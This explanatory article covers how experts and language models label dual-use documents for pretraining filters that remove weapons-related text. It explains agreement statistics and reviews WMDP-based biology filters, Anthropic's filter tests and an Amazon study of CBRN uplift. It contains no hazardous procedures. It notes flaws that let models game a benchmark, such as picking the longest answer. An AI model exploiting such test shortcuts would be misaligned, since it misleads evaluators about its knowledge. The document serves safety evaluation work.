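# How experts label dual-use documents, and why they disagree

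## What experts are asked to judge, and how their agreement is measured

Dual-use knowledge has legitimate uses but could also help someone cause serious harm. For example, vaccine researchers need to know how a virus gets into a cell, and so would someone trying to build a biological weapon. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn a lot of this knowledge from their training text, so some developers try to remove the most dangerous documents before training. Specialists in biosecurity, weapons and computer security are the obvious people to identify those documents, but they often disagree, partly because of the question they have to answer.

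A pretraining filter removes selected documents from the text on which a language model first trains. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter for biology. The first stage checks each document against a list of terms, such as "pathogen", and keeps those that contain fewer than two, about 92% of documents. The rest can go on to a classifier, a small language model that estimates how likely a document is to contain the unwanted material, and the filter removes those that score above a set threshold. With the classifier, the filter keeps many documents that the word list alone would remove. In the more specialised text used late in training, the list alone removed 9.36% of documents, while the two stages together removed 4.96%. Models trained on filtered text resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on biothreat material, though they could still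 use such material when a user supplied it.

The classifier learns from documents labelled as hazardous or ordinary biology, rather than from a programmed definition of danger. O'Brien and colleagues used 198,184 labelled examples. Experts had labelled the biology documents, and a language model had labelled the general text. Mistakes in the labels can lead the classifier to make mistakes when it filters the training text. *DETER* (2026), a study of suppressing medical knowledge in language models, describes two such mistakes. The classifier can miss a hazardous document, which the model can then learn from, or wrongly flag a useful document, which is then removed. *DETER* did not vary the quality of its classifier, so it does not show the effect of a given error rate.

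Lay annotators can judge whether a comment is rude, but judging whether a document is hazardous usually takes an expert. A frightening newspaper story about an outbreak may contain nothing that anyone could use, while a dry paragraph in a methods section may contain the one detail that earlier attempts got wrong. To tell them apart, a reader has to know what the obstacles are and which details any practitioner already knows from a textbook. Few people outside the field know this, and expert time is expensive. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, put the cost of labelling 41 papers in their own field, language technology, at about €6,300 in staff time.

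### Three questions behind one label

Annotators are people who assign labels by following a rubric, which is a set of written instructions and definitions. Here they assign hazard labels, which are judgements, either yes/no or on a scale, of how much a piece of text would help someone cause serious harm.

The nearest official category is dual-use research of concern (DURC). The United States Government (2024) applied the term to life sciences research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. "Reasonably" means that people with the relevant scientific expertise would expect the outcome with a non-trivial likelihood. They need not be sure of it, but an outcome they consider highly unlikely does not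 count.

DURC is no longer the governing category in the United States. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) replaced the 2024 policy with one that centres on "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven listed ways and could have serious consequences for society. The new policy relies less on lists of agents and more on case-by-case judgement of risk, but it keeps, almost word for word, the test of what experts would expect. Most studies of how reviewers judge such work still use the term DURC. Unlike a hazard label, which describes a text, DURC describes research, so a project can be DURC while much of what its authors write about it is harmless.

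Annotators who assign a hazard label often merge three questions: whether the text is about a weapon, whether it would help someone make one, and whether developers should withhold it. The answers can easily differ. A history of a disarmament conference is about weapons but doesn't help anyone build one. An engineering manual that never mentions weapons may solve a production problem that a weapon-maker would also face. A standard textbook chapter on how diseases spread gives an attacker some real help, but a developer might still keep it because a model without it would be of little use to a medical student.

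The third question, unlike the first two, requires weighing risks against benefits. The United States Government treated it separately. DURC oversight was meant to preserve the benefits of the research while reducing its risks, and open communication of results remained a goal. A finding of DURC therefore led to a plan for managing the risk, and did not by itself mean that the results should be secret. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could exploit AI safety methods, shows even more clearly that deciding what to withhold is a choice. Filters remove whatever their owner deems unwanted, which can include information about a historical event or a political viewpoint.

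In a two-stage filter, the word list roughly settles the first question, and the classifier, if its labels are good, comes closer to settling the second. The developer decides the third mostly by setting the threshold, and O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. An annotator who marks a document "not hazardous" because students need it has answered the developer's question instead of her own. If a colleague marks the same document "hazardous" because it would help an attacker, their labels conflict even though they may agree about everything in the text.

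### Counting agreement when hazards are rare

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label:

P_o = (items both flag + items neither flags) / all items

Suppose annotators A and B each read the same 1,000 documents. Each flags 20 as hazardous, and 10 documents are in both sets.

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 10 | 10 | 20 |
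| A does not flag | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is (10 + 970) / 1,000, or 98%, but the annotators disagree on 20 documents, twice as many as the 10 they both consider hazardous.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. Imagine that A and B keep flagging 2% of documents but scatter their flags at random. Both would flag a given document with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, and both would pass it with probability 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604. Chance agreement, P_e, is the sum, 0.9608. Kappa is then the share of the remaining room for agreement that the annotators actually fill:

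κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e) = (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) ≈ 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) sets out the scale of the statisticians Landis and Koch, on which 0.41 to 0.60 counts as "moderate". The bands are a convention and don't determine how much agreement a filter for weapons text requires.

Small changes to the example show why 98% raw agreement is weak evidence that A and B recognize the same hazards. If B opened none of the documents and marked every one harmless, raw agreement with A would still be 98%, but kappa would fall to 0. If A and B each flagged 20 documents with no overlap, they would disagree about every hazard either of them found, yet raw agreement would be 96%. If instead half the documents were hazardous and A and B again agreed on 980 of 1,000, each flagging 500, kappa would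 be 0.96. *Systematic Literature Reviews in Software Engineering* (2020) explains that the same raw agreement yields a higher kappa the closer the two labels are to an even split.

The same thing happens in real data. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared two providers by the stage at which their AI commercial recommendations failed, using 7,763 failures from each. The classifications matched 95.1% of the time. About 96% of each provider's failures were at the first stage, so chance alone would have produced 93.0% agreement, and kappa was 0.29.

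Kappa has its own problems when one label dominates. In the example, one more shared flag changes kappa by about 0.05, so a result nominally based on 1,000 documents depends on about thirty of them. Kappa is also exactly 0 whenever one rater gives every item the same label and the other does not, however careful both have been. This probably explains why kappa was 0.00 in *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) even though the two raters agreed on 13 of 14 items.

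Statisticians disagree about how to interpret this, and *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) sets out the two sides. Kilem Gwet objects that kappa estimates chance agreement as though annotators had assigned every label at random, and his alternative coefficient, AC1, uses a different baseline. Helena Kraemer and her colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to achieve when the items are nearly all alike. Kraemer's position seems to fit hazard labels better. Annotators have to pick the same few documents out of a mass of harmless ones, and if they cannot, a low score is correct. AC1 gives A and B about 0.98, but it also gives 0.96 to the pair whose flags never coincided. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) warns more generally that AC1 can be positive even when annotators label at random, as long as they share a skewed rate of flagging.

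More usefully, *Multi-Label Agreement* recommends looking at agreement on positives and agreement on negatives separately. A and B placed 40 flags between them. The 10 flags they share count once for each of them, so 20 of the 40 match and positive agreement is 50%. Negative agreement, calculated the same way, is 99%. These two figures are more informative for a developer than the 98%, and calculating them requires no assumption about how often A and B would agree by chance.

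Basic kappa compares two annotators who have both labelled every document, but expert panels seldom meet those conditions. Krippendorff's alpha allows for several annotators and missing labels, and on an ordered scale it can treat a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5. It compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected if the same pool of labels were assigned to the documents at random. For A and B, alpha is about 0.49, practically the same as kappa.

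The rare-label problem also affects alpha. *Exposía* (2026), a study of how graders assess student research proposals, found that a handful of flags on different items could push alpha below zero while raw agreement stayed high. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also saw this and caution against reading a negative alpha on a very rare category as real disagreement. Their annotators recorded how papers describe human labelling. Across all categories, they agreed 79.2% of the time, with an average alpha of 0.585. Alpha was above 0.8 for facts that a paper either states or omits, such as payment. Agreement was lower where the annotator had to infer something, such as how expert the people in a study really were, and hazard labels nearly always require inference.

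### Agreement is not accuracy

All these coefficients measure how consistently experts label documents, not whether the labels are correct. Two specialists who trained in the same place and learned to overlook the same kind of risk will agree and both be wrong. If a right answer exists, either A or B must be wrong on each of the 20 documents where they differ, but both could also be wrong on any of the 980 where they agree. Automated checks can have the same defect. *DETER* used the same classifier to select the training text and to define some of the test sets, so those tests could miss the same things the classifier missed.

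In many labelling tasks, somebody can look up the answer. When the annotators of Kunilovskaya and colleagues disagreed about what a paper reported, they could go back to the paper. A hazard label is closer to a forecast of what an unknown person might do with a text, and nobody can run an experiment to test it. Parts of the judgement can be checked, such as whether a described procedure works or whether the same detail already appears in textbooks, but the whole judgement seldom can. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), who asked reviewers to rate student projects, state that they had no ground truth about whether stopping a given project deserved serious consideration.

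Both American policies define a foreseeable outcome as one that people with relevant expertise would generally expect. This makes expert opinion the standard, so when experts disagree, the definition gives no other basis for deciding who is right.

### Four sources of disagreement

A low kappa shows that annotators disagree, but not why. Greene and colleagues discuss several sources of disagreement among dual-use reviewers, which reduce to four for labelling. A hypothetical technical note on keeping a hazardous Substance X stable during transport helps to tell them apart.

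Two annotators may disagree because one of them made a mistake or doesn't know a relevant fact. For example, she might skim the paragraph that matters, or not know that X normally spoils before anyone can misuse it. She changes her label once someone shows her the paragraph or tells her the fact.

Experts may disagree because the rubric is unclear. They are asked to identify "weapons-relevant" text but are not told whether an industrial poison such as X counts as a weapon. One project in the study by Greene and colleagues involved engineering bacteria to make psilocybin, a hallucinogen that many countries ban. Experts and students rated the project's risk very differently, possibly because they disagreed about whether making illegal drugs is a dual-use matter, though Greene and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, a line about illegal drugs in the instructions might have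 prevented the disagreement.

Annotators can also hold different threat models, or assumptions about who might do harm, with what skills and resources, and by what route. One annotator might consider a note on moving X useless because he pictures an amateur who could never obtain X. Another might picture a trained chemist who already has X and lacks only a way to move it. Each label may be right for the attacker its annotator has in mind, but the two will keep arguing without progress until someone asks who that attacker is.

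Finally, people tolerate different amounts of risk. Both annotators may estimate a one-in-ten-thousand chance that the note ever contributes to an attack, but one thinks that is too high for any document, while the other accepts it because so many firms need to ship X safely. No fact about X will change either annotator's mind. A developer can set a common threshold for everyone to apply, but that is a policy decision, and expertise in chemistry gives nobody special authority to make it.

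The label looks the same in all four cases. Greene and colleagues used a form that asked reviewers for the likelihood and size of harm and an overall rating. They found that it did not capture exactly what reviewers thought could go wrong, and they recommend asking for the specific harm and the mechanism reviewers imagine. Published work on labelling rarely includes enough information to work out the cause afterwards. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to help examine 2,667 labelling tasks in language-technology papers. Only 18.7% of the tasks came with any information about how the annotators had trained, and only 34.1% came with the guidelines they had followed.

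## Who labelled the text behind published training-data filters

Most of the expert judgement in O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter came from the people who built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions that tests a language model's knowledge of subjects close to weapons, using facts that are harmless in themselves. Along with the questions, they released two collections of biology papers from PubMed, a database of medical research. O'Brien and colleagues used the first collection as examples of hazardous text and the second as examples of ordinary biology.

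### How WMDP's experts chose the papers

The first collection holds 24,453 papers, including those the experts used to write the questions. The second holds 66,360 papers, which WMDP's makers sampled from general biology, leaving out everything in the first collection and using keywords to screen out the topics of the biosecurity questions. A paper's label therefore depends on its topic and on how it entered the collection. A paper on viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into cells in gene therapy, could be in the first collection because they are one of the exam's six topics, even if the paper would not help anyone make a weapon.

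The version of the study that O'Brien and colleagues published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, still calls these papers "expert-labeled". The label is partly fair, since experts chose the topics and the sources. But the study does not describe any expert reading each paper and rating its hazard, and it does not report how often two experts would have sorted a paper the same way. Outsiders would struggle to reconstruct the choices, because WMDP's makers published neither their keywords nor a record of which paper each question was based on.

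WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, but the exam still had faults. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for guessing. Three language models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the answer options alone. These faults are in the exam rather than the papers, but the question-writers made them despite knowing the biology.

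### How 15,231 papers became 67,517 hazardous examples

O'Brien and colleagues had 15,231 hazardous papers left for training after setting some aside for testing. They worried that a classifier trained only on scientific papers would do badly on lectures, news stories and exams, so they added two other kinds of example. First, one of Meta's Llama models (the study is inconsistent about which) rewrote each hazardous paper and some of the ordinary ones as lectures, articles and exams, which kept the labels of their source papers. Second, Llama 3.3 70B labelled about 75,000 web pages that the word list had flagged, most of which went into the training set.

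| Source of the training example | Hazardous | Not hazardous | Share of all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents released with WMDP | 15,231 | 59,041 | 37.5% |
| Rewrites by a Llama model | 45,801 | 18,575 | 32.5% |
| Web pages labelled by Llama 3.3 70B | 6,485 | 53,051 | 30.0% |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 | 100% |

Fewer than a quarter of the hazardous examples are papers that WMDP's experts selected. About two-thirds are rewrites. The study reports no expert check of the web pages, or of whether the rewrites kept what had made the originals hazardous. The researchers adjusted Llama's instructions until its labels did well on held-out documents, most of which came from WMDP or were rewrites of its papers. Llama's labels thus extend WMDP's sorting to kinds of text that its experts never sorted. The "not hazardous" column includes WMDP's documents on offensive hacking, because the filter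 only had to catch biology.

The word list had even less human input. Llama 3.3 70B extracted terms from the hazardous papers, then checked that each was relevant to biological risk. O'Brien and colleagues kept a term if hazardous papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences. The 6,178 terms on the final list include "bioinformatics" and "immunosuppressive therapies".

On test documents with labels from WMDP and Llama, the word list caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged carried a hazardous label. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure how accurate either filter was on the real training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too hard. They instead looked at a few randomly chosen documents that the two-stage filter had removed, and concluded that their filters probably remove a lot of harmless text. The documents they print include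 a news story about oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer. A non-specialist can spot these errors, but it might well take a specialist to recognise a hazardous document that the filter had missed, and there were none of those in the sample because it included only removed documents.

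The low threshold explains part of the over-removal. The filter removed a document if any passage in it scored above 0.0105, which means the classifier estimated roughly a 1% chance that the passage was hazardous. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed 2% of the text used late in training instead of 5%.

For the late-stage text, the study compared a "strong" filter, which used the word list alone, with a "weak" one that added the classifier, so the two differ only where the classifier released a document that the word list had flagged. They mostly agreed on scientific papers and general web pages. They disagreed far more on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, where O'Brien and colleagues think most of what the weak filter removed was probably harmless. This fits the classifier's training examples, which were mostly papers, rewrites of papers and general web pages.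 The agreement on scientific papers is weak evidence that either filter was right, because the word list and the classifier were both built using the same WMDP papers and would share any blind spot that WMDP's experts had.

The main evidence that the filter catches enough is that filtered models do badly on WMDP. In a version of the test that hides the answer options, the model with the strong filter got 24% of the questions right, about what guessing would give, while the unfiltered model got 36%. The experiment set out to discover whether removing text like WMDP's papers removes the knowledge that WMDP tests, and it evidently does. O'Brien and colleagues say they took the existing benchmark as their target and did not try to settle where the boundary of acceptable knowledge should lie.

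### Anthropic's filter and its synthetic test

WMDP appears again in an experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested six ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons so that they could remove it. The method that took the least compute searched for names on a list of hazardous items. Others used simple word statistics, or checked whether a model trained on harmful text could predict a document much better than an ordinary model could. The best methods used either a large model that applied a written set of rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, to each document, or a much smaller model trained on examples labelled harmful or harmless.

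Chen and colleagues refer readers to earlier work on classifiers for details of those examples, and their own account mentions no expert annotators. They had no labelled documents for testing the classifiers, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. They labelled its answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions as harmless. They labelled answers to WMDP questions as harmful, and generated these with a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests. Each answer's label therefore depended on the question, and WMDP's makers had chosen the harmful questions.

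The large model, which was also Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did best on this test, with an F1 score of 0.96 against the small model's 0.94. (F1 combines the share of hazards caught with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) This ranking did not carry over to real training text, so a near-perfect score on model-written documents was a poor guide to how well the filter would work. When Chen and colleagues used the large model as a second step after the small one, language models trained on the filtered text did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered text. They suggest that real documents may differ too much from the synthetic ones, or that harm may be harder to spell out in a prompt than to learn from examples.

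They also read some of the documents their classifiers had flagged and found that these contained the material they wanted to remove. They do not report how many documents they read, who read them or whether the readers ever disagreed. Like the spot check of the biology filter, this check covered only flagged documents.

The final filter used the small model alone and cut accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. The reported 33% relative reduction refers to accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, which fell from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. Scores on tests of harmless knowledge did not drop significantly.

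Both experiments measured success with questions from WMDP, so text that would help an attacker but lies outside WMDP's topics could have stayed in the training data without lowering either filter's measured success. Other developers have disclosed less. O'Brien and colleagues note that by 2025 several leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful text, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

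### Models in place of experts

Expert time is expensive, which is an obvious reason to use models as annotators. In *SciHazard*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had doctoral candidates rate AI answers to dangerous scientific questions, and each answer took 1.47 hours on average. At that pace, reading the 24,453 papers in WMDP's first collection once would take about 36,000 hours, or some twenty working years. The raters had to check facts and work out what an attacker could do with each answer, so labelling for a filter would be quicker, but even a tenth of that time would be a lot to pay specialists for.

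*SciHazard*, a benchmark of 2,400 dangerous questions and 600 harmless ones, also reports very close agreement between a committee of models and human experts. Li and colleagues had three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, separately rate each question's severity from 1 to 5. The majority decided the level, and human experts settled ties. On a sample of 360 questions, the committee chose the same level as the experts 91.38% of the time and was never more than one level off. The weighted kappa was 0.96.

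Weighted kappa, like alpha on an ordered scale, counts larger disagreements more heavily, here by the square of their size:

κ_w = 1 − (average squared gap between the labels) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

The committee was off by one level on about 31 of the 360 questions, so its average squared error was 31/360, or 0.086. A kappa of 0.96 implies that the average squared error expected by chance is about 2.2. If the committee had been off by two levels on the same 31 questions, kappa would have been about 0.84, although the committee would still have matched the experts on 91% of questions.

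The models mostly had to look things up. Half of the severity rating depended on how strictly existing rules control the substance or subject in the question, which is a matter of record. The other half depended on the question's purpose, from purely defensive to openly weapon-making, and a fixed table combined the two halves into a level. A defensive question was always level 1, however dangerous the substance. Li and colleagues describe this as applying rules rather than making a subjective judgement. They do not report how often the experts agreed with one another on the 360 questions.

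Experts agreed much less when they had to judge harm itself. Three doctoral candidates gave each of 173 AI answers an overall harm score from 1 to 5, and Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.568. They agreed more on two narrower questions, with an alpha of 0.811 for whether someone could carry out what the answer described and 0.768 for how much it added to what was already public. Li and colleagues conclude that an overall score makes raters weigh feasibility against consequences, each in their own way. This is plausible, but every level of the narrower scales had a description, while the levels of the overall scale had only names such as "minor harm" and "moderate harm". Better definitions might have raised agreement on the overall score too.

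Models also had difficulty with the harder judgement. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the three committee members, rated the same answers for overall harm, and its weighted kappa with a score built from the experts' narrower ratings was 0.147. Some of that gap may come from using the scale differently, since its scores were about two points off on average. In a second test, Li and colleagues changed critical values in answers to 200 harmful questions so that the procedures would no longer work. The scores of model judges that gave a single overall rating hardly changed. This result is more worrying for anyone who wants to filter technical text, because a developer would hire an expert to notice whether a procedure works.

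Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, used five models instead of human annotators. The models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, sorted 3,133 prompts from public safety tests into requests for working code and requests for information. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was 0.876. But the labels describe only the form of the answer requested, not how dangerous it would be. A request for a program that secretly records someone's typing is labelled "code", and a request for a detailed plan for a terrorist attack is labelled "knowledge".

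Two decisions may also have inflated the kappa figure. Young and Moody dropped the options "mixed" and "unclear" after a trial run in which the models agreed less, mostly because they disagreed about which prompts were mixed. They also calculated kappa only for the 2,488 prompts to which all five models gave a usable answer, and the missing fifth may have included more of the prompts that were hard to label. Even so, kappa fell to 0.775 for prompts from the source with the most borderline cases.

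Young and Moody acknowledge that they have no human baseline, but argue that models from different companies are unlikely to share the same mistakes. They also cite a study of conversational safety in which GPT-4's ratings correlated with the reference labels at 0.59, compared with 0.51 for the median human annotator. These are reasonable grounds for using a panel of models instead of one, but agreement between the models cannot show that their mistakes are independent. Suppose each of five models mislabels 10% of documents. If the mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on less than 1% of documents. If all five make the same mistakes, perhaps because they were trained on the same web pages, the majority is wrong on 10%, even though kappa is 1.

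Comparing a model with a consensus label has a different weakness, because the consensus can hide disagreement among the experts. Suppose three experts label 100 documents as hazardous or harmless, and all agree on 60 but split two to one on the other 40. Any two of them would agree on only about 73 documents on average, yet a model could match the majority label on all 100.

A more informative test compares the model's agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement with one another on the same items. Figures from Li and colleagues make this comparison possible for the 173 answers. When they combined each expert's narrower ratings into one score, the average weighted kappa between pairs of experts was 0.848. This is slightly inflated because the formula also includes the question's severity level, which is the same for every rater. Their best automated method, in which a model works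 through a checklist and searches the web before scoring, reached 0.774 with the experts. This method therefore came fairly close to the experts' level of agreement on AI answers to dangerous questions. Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report such a comparison for training documents.

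## Recruiting and instructing an expert panel: Amazon's 2026 study

The published filters come with little detail about how their experts were chosen or instructed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives much more detail for a related task, in which experts graded attack plans written by non-experts instead of grading training documents. The researchers came from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, a firm that had already run expert tests for Amazon. They wanted to know whether an unreleased language model helps people with little training plan a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack better than the internet does.

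The 527 participants wrote plans for fictional scenarios. Some had the model, some had only a search engine, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model on a second day. The experts then scored the plans. The model's help counted as "material" only in the radiological domain. To count, it had to produce a statistically significant gain of at least 10% of a measure's range, both for new plans and for revised ones.

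Scoring a plan is easier than labelling a document in one respect, because each scenario fixed the attacker's skills and budget. All the raters therefore had the same attacker in mind, whereas a training document could reach anyone. But a developer who wants hazard labels also has to find qualified people, tell them what to judge and decide what to do when they disagree.

### Who qualified

The study lists 46 technical experts: 12 for chemical weapons, 12 for biological, 11 for radiological and 11 for nuclear. Each needed either a doctorate in the relevant field (finished or at an advanced stage), specific expertise in that type of weapon or, for the radiological and nuclear groups, decades of technical work at nuclear reactors. Gupta and colleagues preferred experts whose doctorates were closely related to the weapon in the scenario.

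Another 32 operational experts judged the non-scientific side of the plans, such as whether the police would catch the attacker. Each had a doctorate on the tactics of terrorists, organised criminals or similar groups, had published substantial peer-reviewed work on the subject, or had long experience (typically ten years or more) in military, intelligence or police work on terrorism or organised crime.

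Those figures add up to 78, but elsewhere the paper gives a total of 67 experts. According to the paper, the radiological and nuclear experts "largely coincided". If they were the same 11 people, the total is 12 + 12 + 11 + 32 = 67, although the paper does not show this calculation.

These are all credentials, and the study describes no test of how well a candidate could rate a plan. A chemist near the end of her doctorate could join without having studied a weapon. She could probably tell whether a reaction would work, but might not know at which step earlier attackers had failed. Even "biologist" can be too broad a category. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a Meta model with human experts on a molecular biology exam by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The experts answered only the questions in their own areas.

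### What the experts rated

Technical experts scored each stage of a plan, such as obtaining materials or producing the weapon, for accuracy and completeness on 11-point scales. They also estimated the attacker's chance of completing each stage, as a percentage. Operational experts estimated the attacker's chance of completing the non-scientific parts of each stage, and the chance that security forces would stop him at that stage. Both panels then estimated how likely the whole plan was to deliver the weapon and to cause mass casualties.

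The instructions required raters to judge each stage as if all earlier ones had succeeded, even if they had just given production a very low score. The same rule would suit document labelling, because most documents cover one step at most. Without it, an annotator might approve a dangerous paragraph because she doubts that anyone would get far enough to need it.

A second rule leaves more room for disagreement. Because participants had written under time pressure, raters were not to penalise brief bullet points if they felt fairly certain the writer could have supplied the detail, but were to lower the score if a crucial step was missing altogether. Two experts can easily guess differently about what an unknown writer knew. The published excerpts from the instructions also do not describe what a 3 or a 7 looks like, so some raters may have been stricter than others.

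The researchers told technical experts that they did not need to know which steps were wrong or missing, or why. This must have saved a lot of time, but it left out the information that Greene and colleagues recommend collecting from dual-use reviewers. If one expert gives a 2 and another an 8, nobody can tell whether the first spotted a fatal error.

On the two questions that both panels answered, their averages for plans written or revised with the model sometimes differed widely:

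| Estimated chance | Technical experts | Operational experts | Study's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical: weapon delivered | 11% | 23% | 55% |
| Chemical: mass casualties | 11% | 19% | 3% |
| Biological: weapon delivered | 7% | 25% | 26% |
| Biological: mass casualties | 2.6% | 19.6% | 4% |
| Radiological: weapon delivered | 23% | 25% | 7% |
| Radiological: mass casualties | 21% | 21% | 2% |

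Gupta and colleagues based the thresholds on how often past plots had succeeded, and compared each with the lower of the two panels' averages. Using the lower average decided the result for biological mass casualties, because the technical experts' 2.6% is below the threshold, while the operational experts' 19.6% is nearly five times the threshold. The overall verdict on biological plans would have been the same with the higher average, because neither panel's estimate for delivery reached the 26% threshold.

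Perhaps the operational experts could not see where the biology would fail, though the study did not test this. The panels nearly agreed on radiological plans, so the operational experts were not more pessimistic about everything. A developer building a filter may get quite different labels by recruiting only former intelligence officers than by recruiting only microbiologists.

### Keeping raters blind

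The experts did not know whether a model had helped with a plan. Staff removed giveaway remarks such as "the LLM told me..." before the plans were checked again and uploaded to the rating platform. Otherwise, an expert who already believed that language models were dangerous might have scored the assisted plans higher.

Some experts might still have guessed which version of a plan they were rating, because the 178 people in the group that revised its plans each produced two versions, and anyone who received both could probably tell which came second. The study does not report how it assigned plans to raters. The equivalent precaution in document labelling would be to hide from the experts whether a word list had flagged a document and what score a classifier had given it.

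### An extra rater who does not settle the dispute

Two technical and two operational experts rated each plan independently. If scores differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale, or by at least 30 points on a percentage scale, another technical or operational expert rated the plan. A plan could therefore have four to six raters.

Gupta and colleagues call the extra rater an "adjudicator", which usually means someone who decides the matter. But they averaged all the scores, so the extra rater only contributed one more score. When Kunilovskaya and colleagues recorded how language-technology papers handle disagreement, they counted simple averaging as leaving the disagreement unresolved.

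Suppose technical experts score an invented plan involving Substance X for completeness, from 0 to 10:

| First expert | Second expert | Extra expert | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | not needed | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |

In the third row, the first expert gives a 2 because a crucial step is missing, and the second gives an 8 because she thinks any trained person would fill it in. The extra expert agrees with her. If the extra expert's decision were binding, the score would be 8, but the average is 6, which none of the three chose. The first two rows have the same average even though the experts roughly agree in one and completely disagree in the other.

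This matters less in Amazon's study than it would in a filter. The study compared averages over dozens of plans, so random errors in individual scores partly cancel out. A filter has to keep or remove each document, and a document with an average score of 5 could stay in the training data even though one expert had good reason to give it an 8.

The trigger also works badly for small probabilities. If one expert puts the chance of mass casualties at 1% and another at 25%, the gap is 24 points, so no extra rater steps in. Yet one estimate is 25 times the other, and the two fall on opposite sides of the 4% threshold for biological plans.

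Gupta and colleagues report no measure of agreement, such as kappa or alpha, in the main text or appendices, nor how often the extra rater was needed. They could have calculated these figures, because each panel gave every plan two independent ratings. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, under which evaluators should report who the graders were, how they graded and how far they agreed. Gupta and colleagues cite the standard and report the first two but not the third. The standard is mainly for question-and-answer tests, but the case for reporting agreement is just as strong here. Noisy ratings make a real difference between groups harder to detect, and the study found no material uplift in three of the four domains.

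### Training and checking annotators

The study also describes no training or practice round for its raters, though both are standard advice for annotation projects. An appendix mentions a "calibration test" for the nuclear domain but does not explain it. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, recommend starting with a pilot round that contains as many difficult cases as possible, to reveal problems with the instructions before most of the money is spent. Annotators should then work in batches, with checks and corrections between them.

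Experts also need training, because they know their field but not the project's rules. An earlier review that Klie and colleagues cite found that agreement rose with the quality and intensity of training. Few projects seem to act on this. Of 298 papers with human annotators, 22% mentioned a pilot, 18% mentioned training and only one paper mentioned training experts. A single researcher recorded all these figures, and papers may not mention every pilot or training session that took place.

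The more recent survey by Kunilovskaya and colleagues suggests slow improvement in language-technology research. The share of tasks with reported training rose from 12.9% in 2018–2021 to 21.0% in 2022–2025, while the share using highly specialised annotators rose faster, from 19.2% to 37.2%.

*ADRA-Bank* (2025), a test of AI research assistants, used a fuller procedure. Its domain experts first summarised the same pilot papers and reviewed one another's work. Two experts then annotated each item, and a senior annotator settled their differences through discussion. Before those discussions, Cohen's kappa was 0.89. Training may have helped, but there was no untrained group for comparison. Identifying a paper's core claims is also probably easier than forecasting what an attacker could do with it.

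Project organizers can also mix in control items with known answers to find annotators who need more training. Klie and colleagues found control questions in only 9% of papers. For hazard labels, the "known" answer is usually another expert's opinion, so a control item mostly tests whether an annotator follows the project's standard.

Control items that every panel rates would also have helped to interpret one of Amazon's results. The experts judged that 69% of the model-assisted chemical plans reached expert-level instruction, but only 19% of the biological ones. If the technical panels gave these ratings, different people judged the two sets, and the biologists may just have been stricter. Strictness is less likely to explain the gap between radiological plans (68%) and nuclear plans (26%), since mostly the same experts would have rated both.

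One person's standards can also drift. Klie and colleagues point out that annotators are often unsure at first and change as they gain experience, so their early labels may not match their later ones. Asking them to relabel a few early documents would reveal any such change.

The final labels need checking too, and small samples can be misleading. Klie and colleagues describe a language dataset whose makers inspected 300 items and estimated an error rate of about 6.7%, while a later check of every item found 23.9%. Klie and colleagues recommend inspecting at least 500 items. If 2% of documents are hazardous, though, a random sample of 500 will contain only about ten hazardous ones, so a filter's developer would also have to sample from the flagged documents.

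### Handling dangerous material with few qualified people

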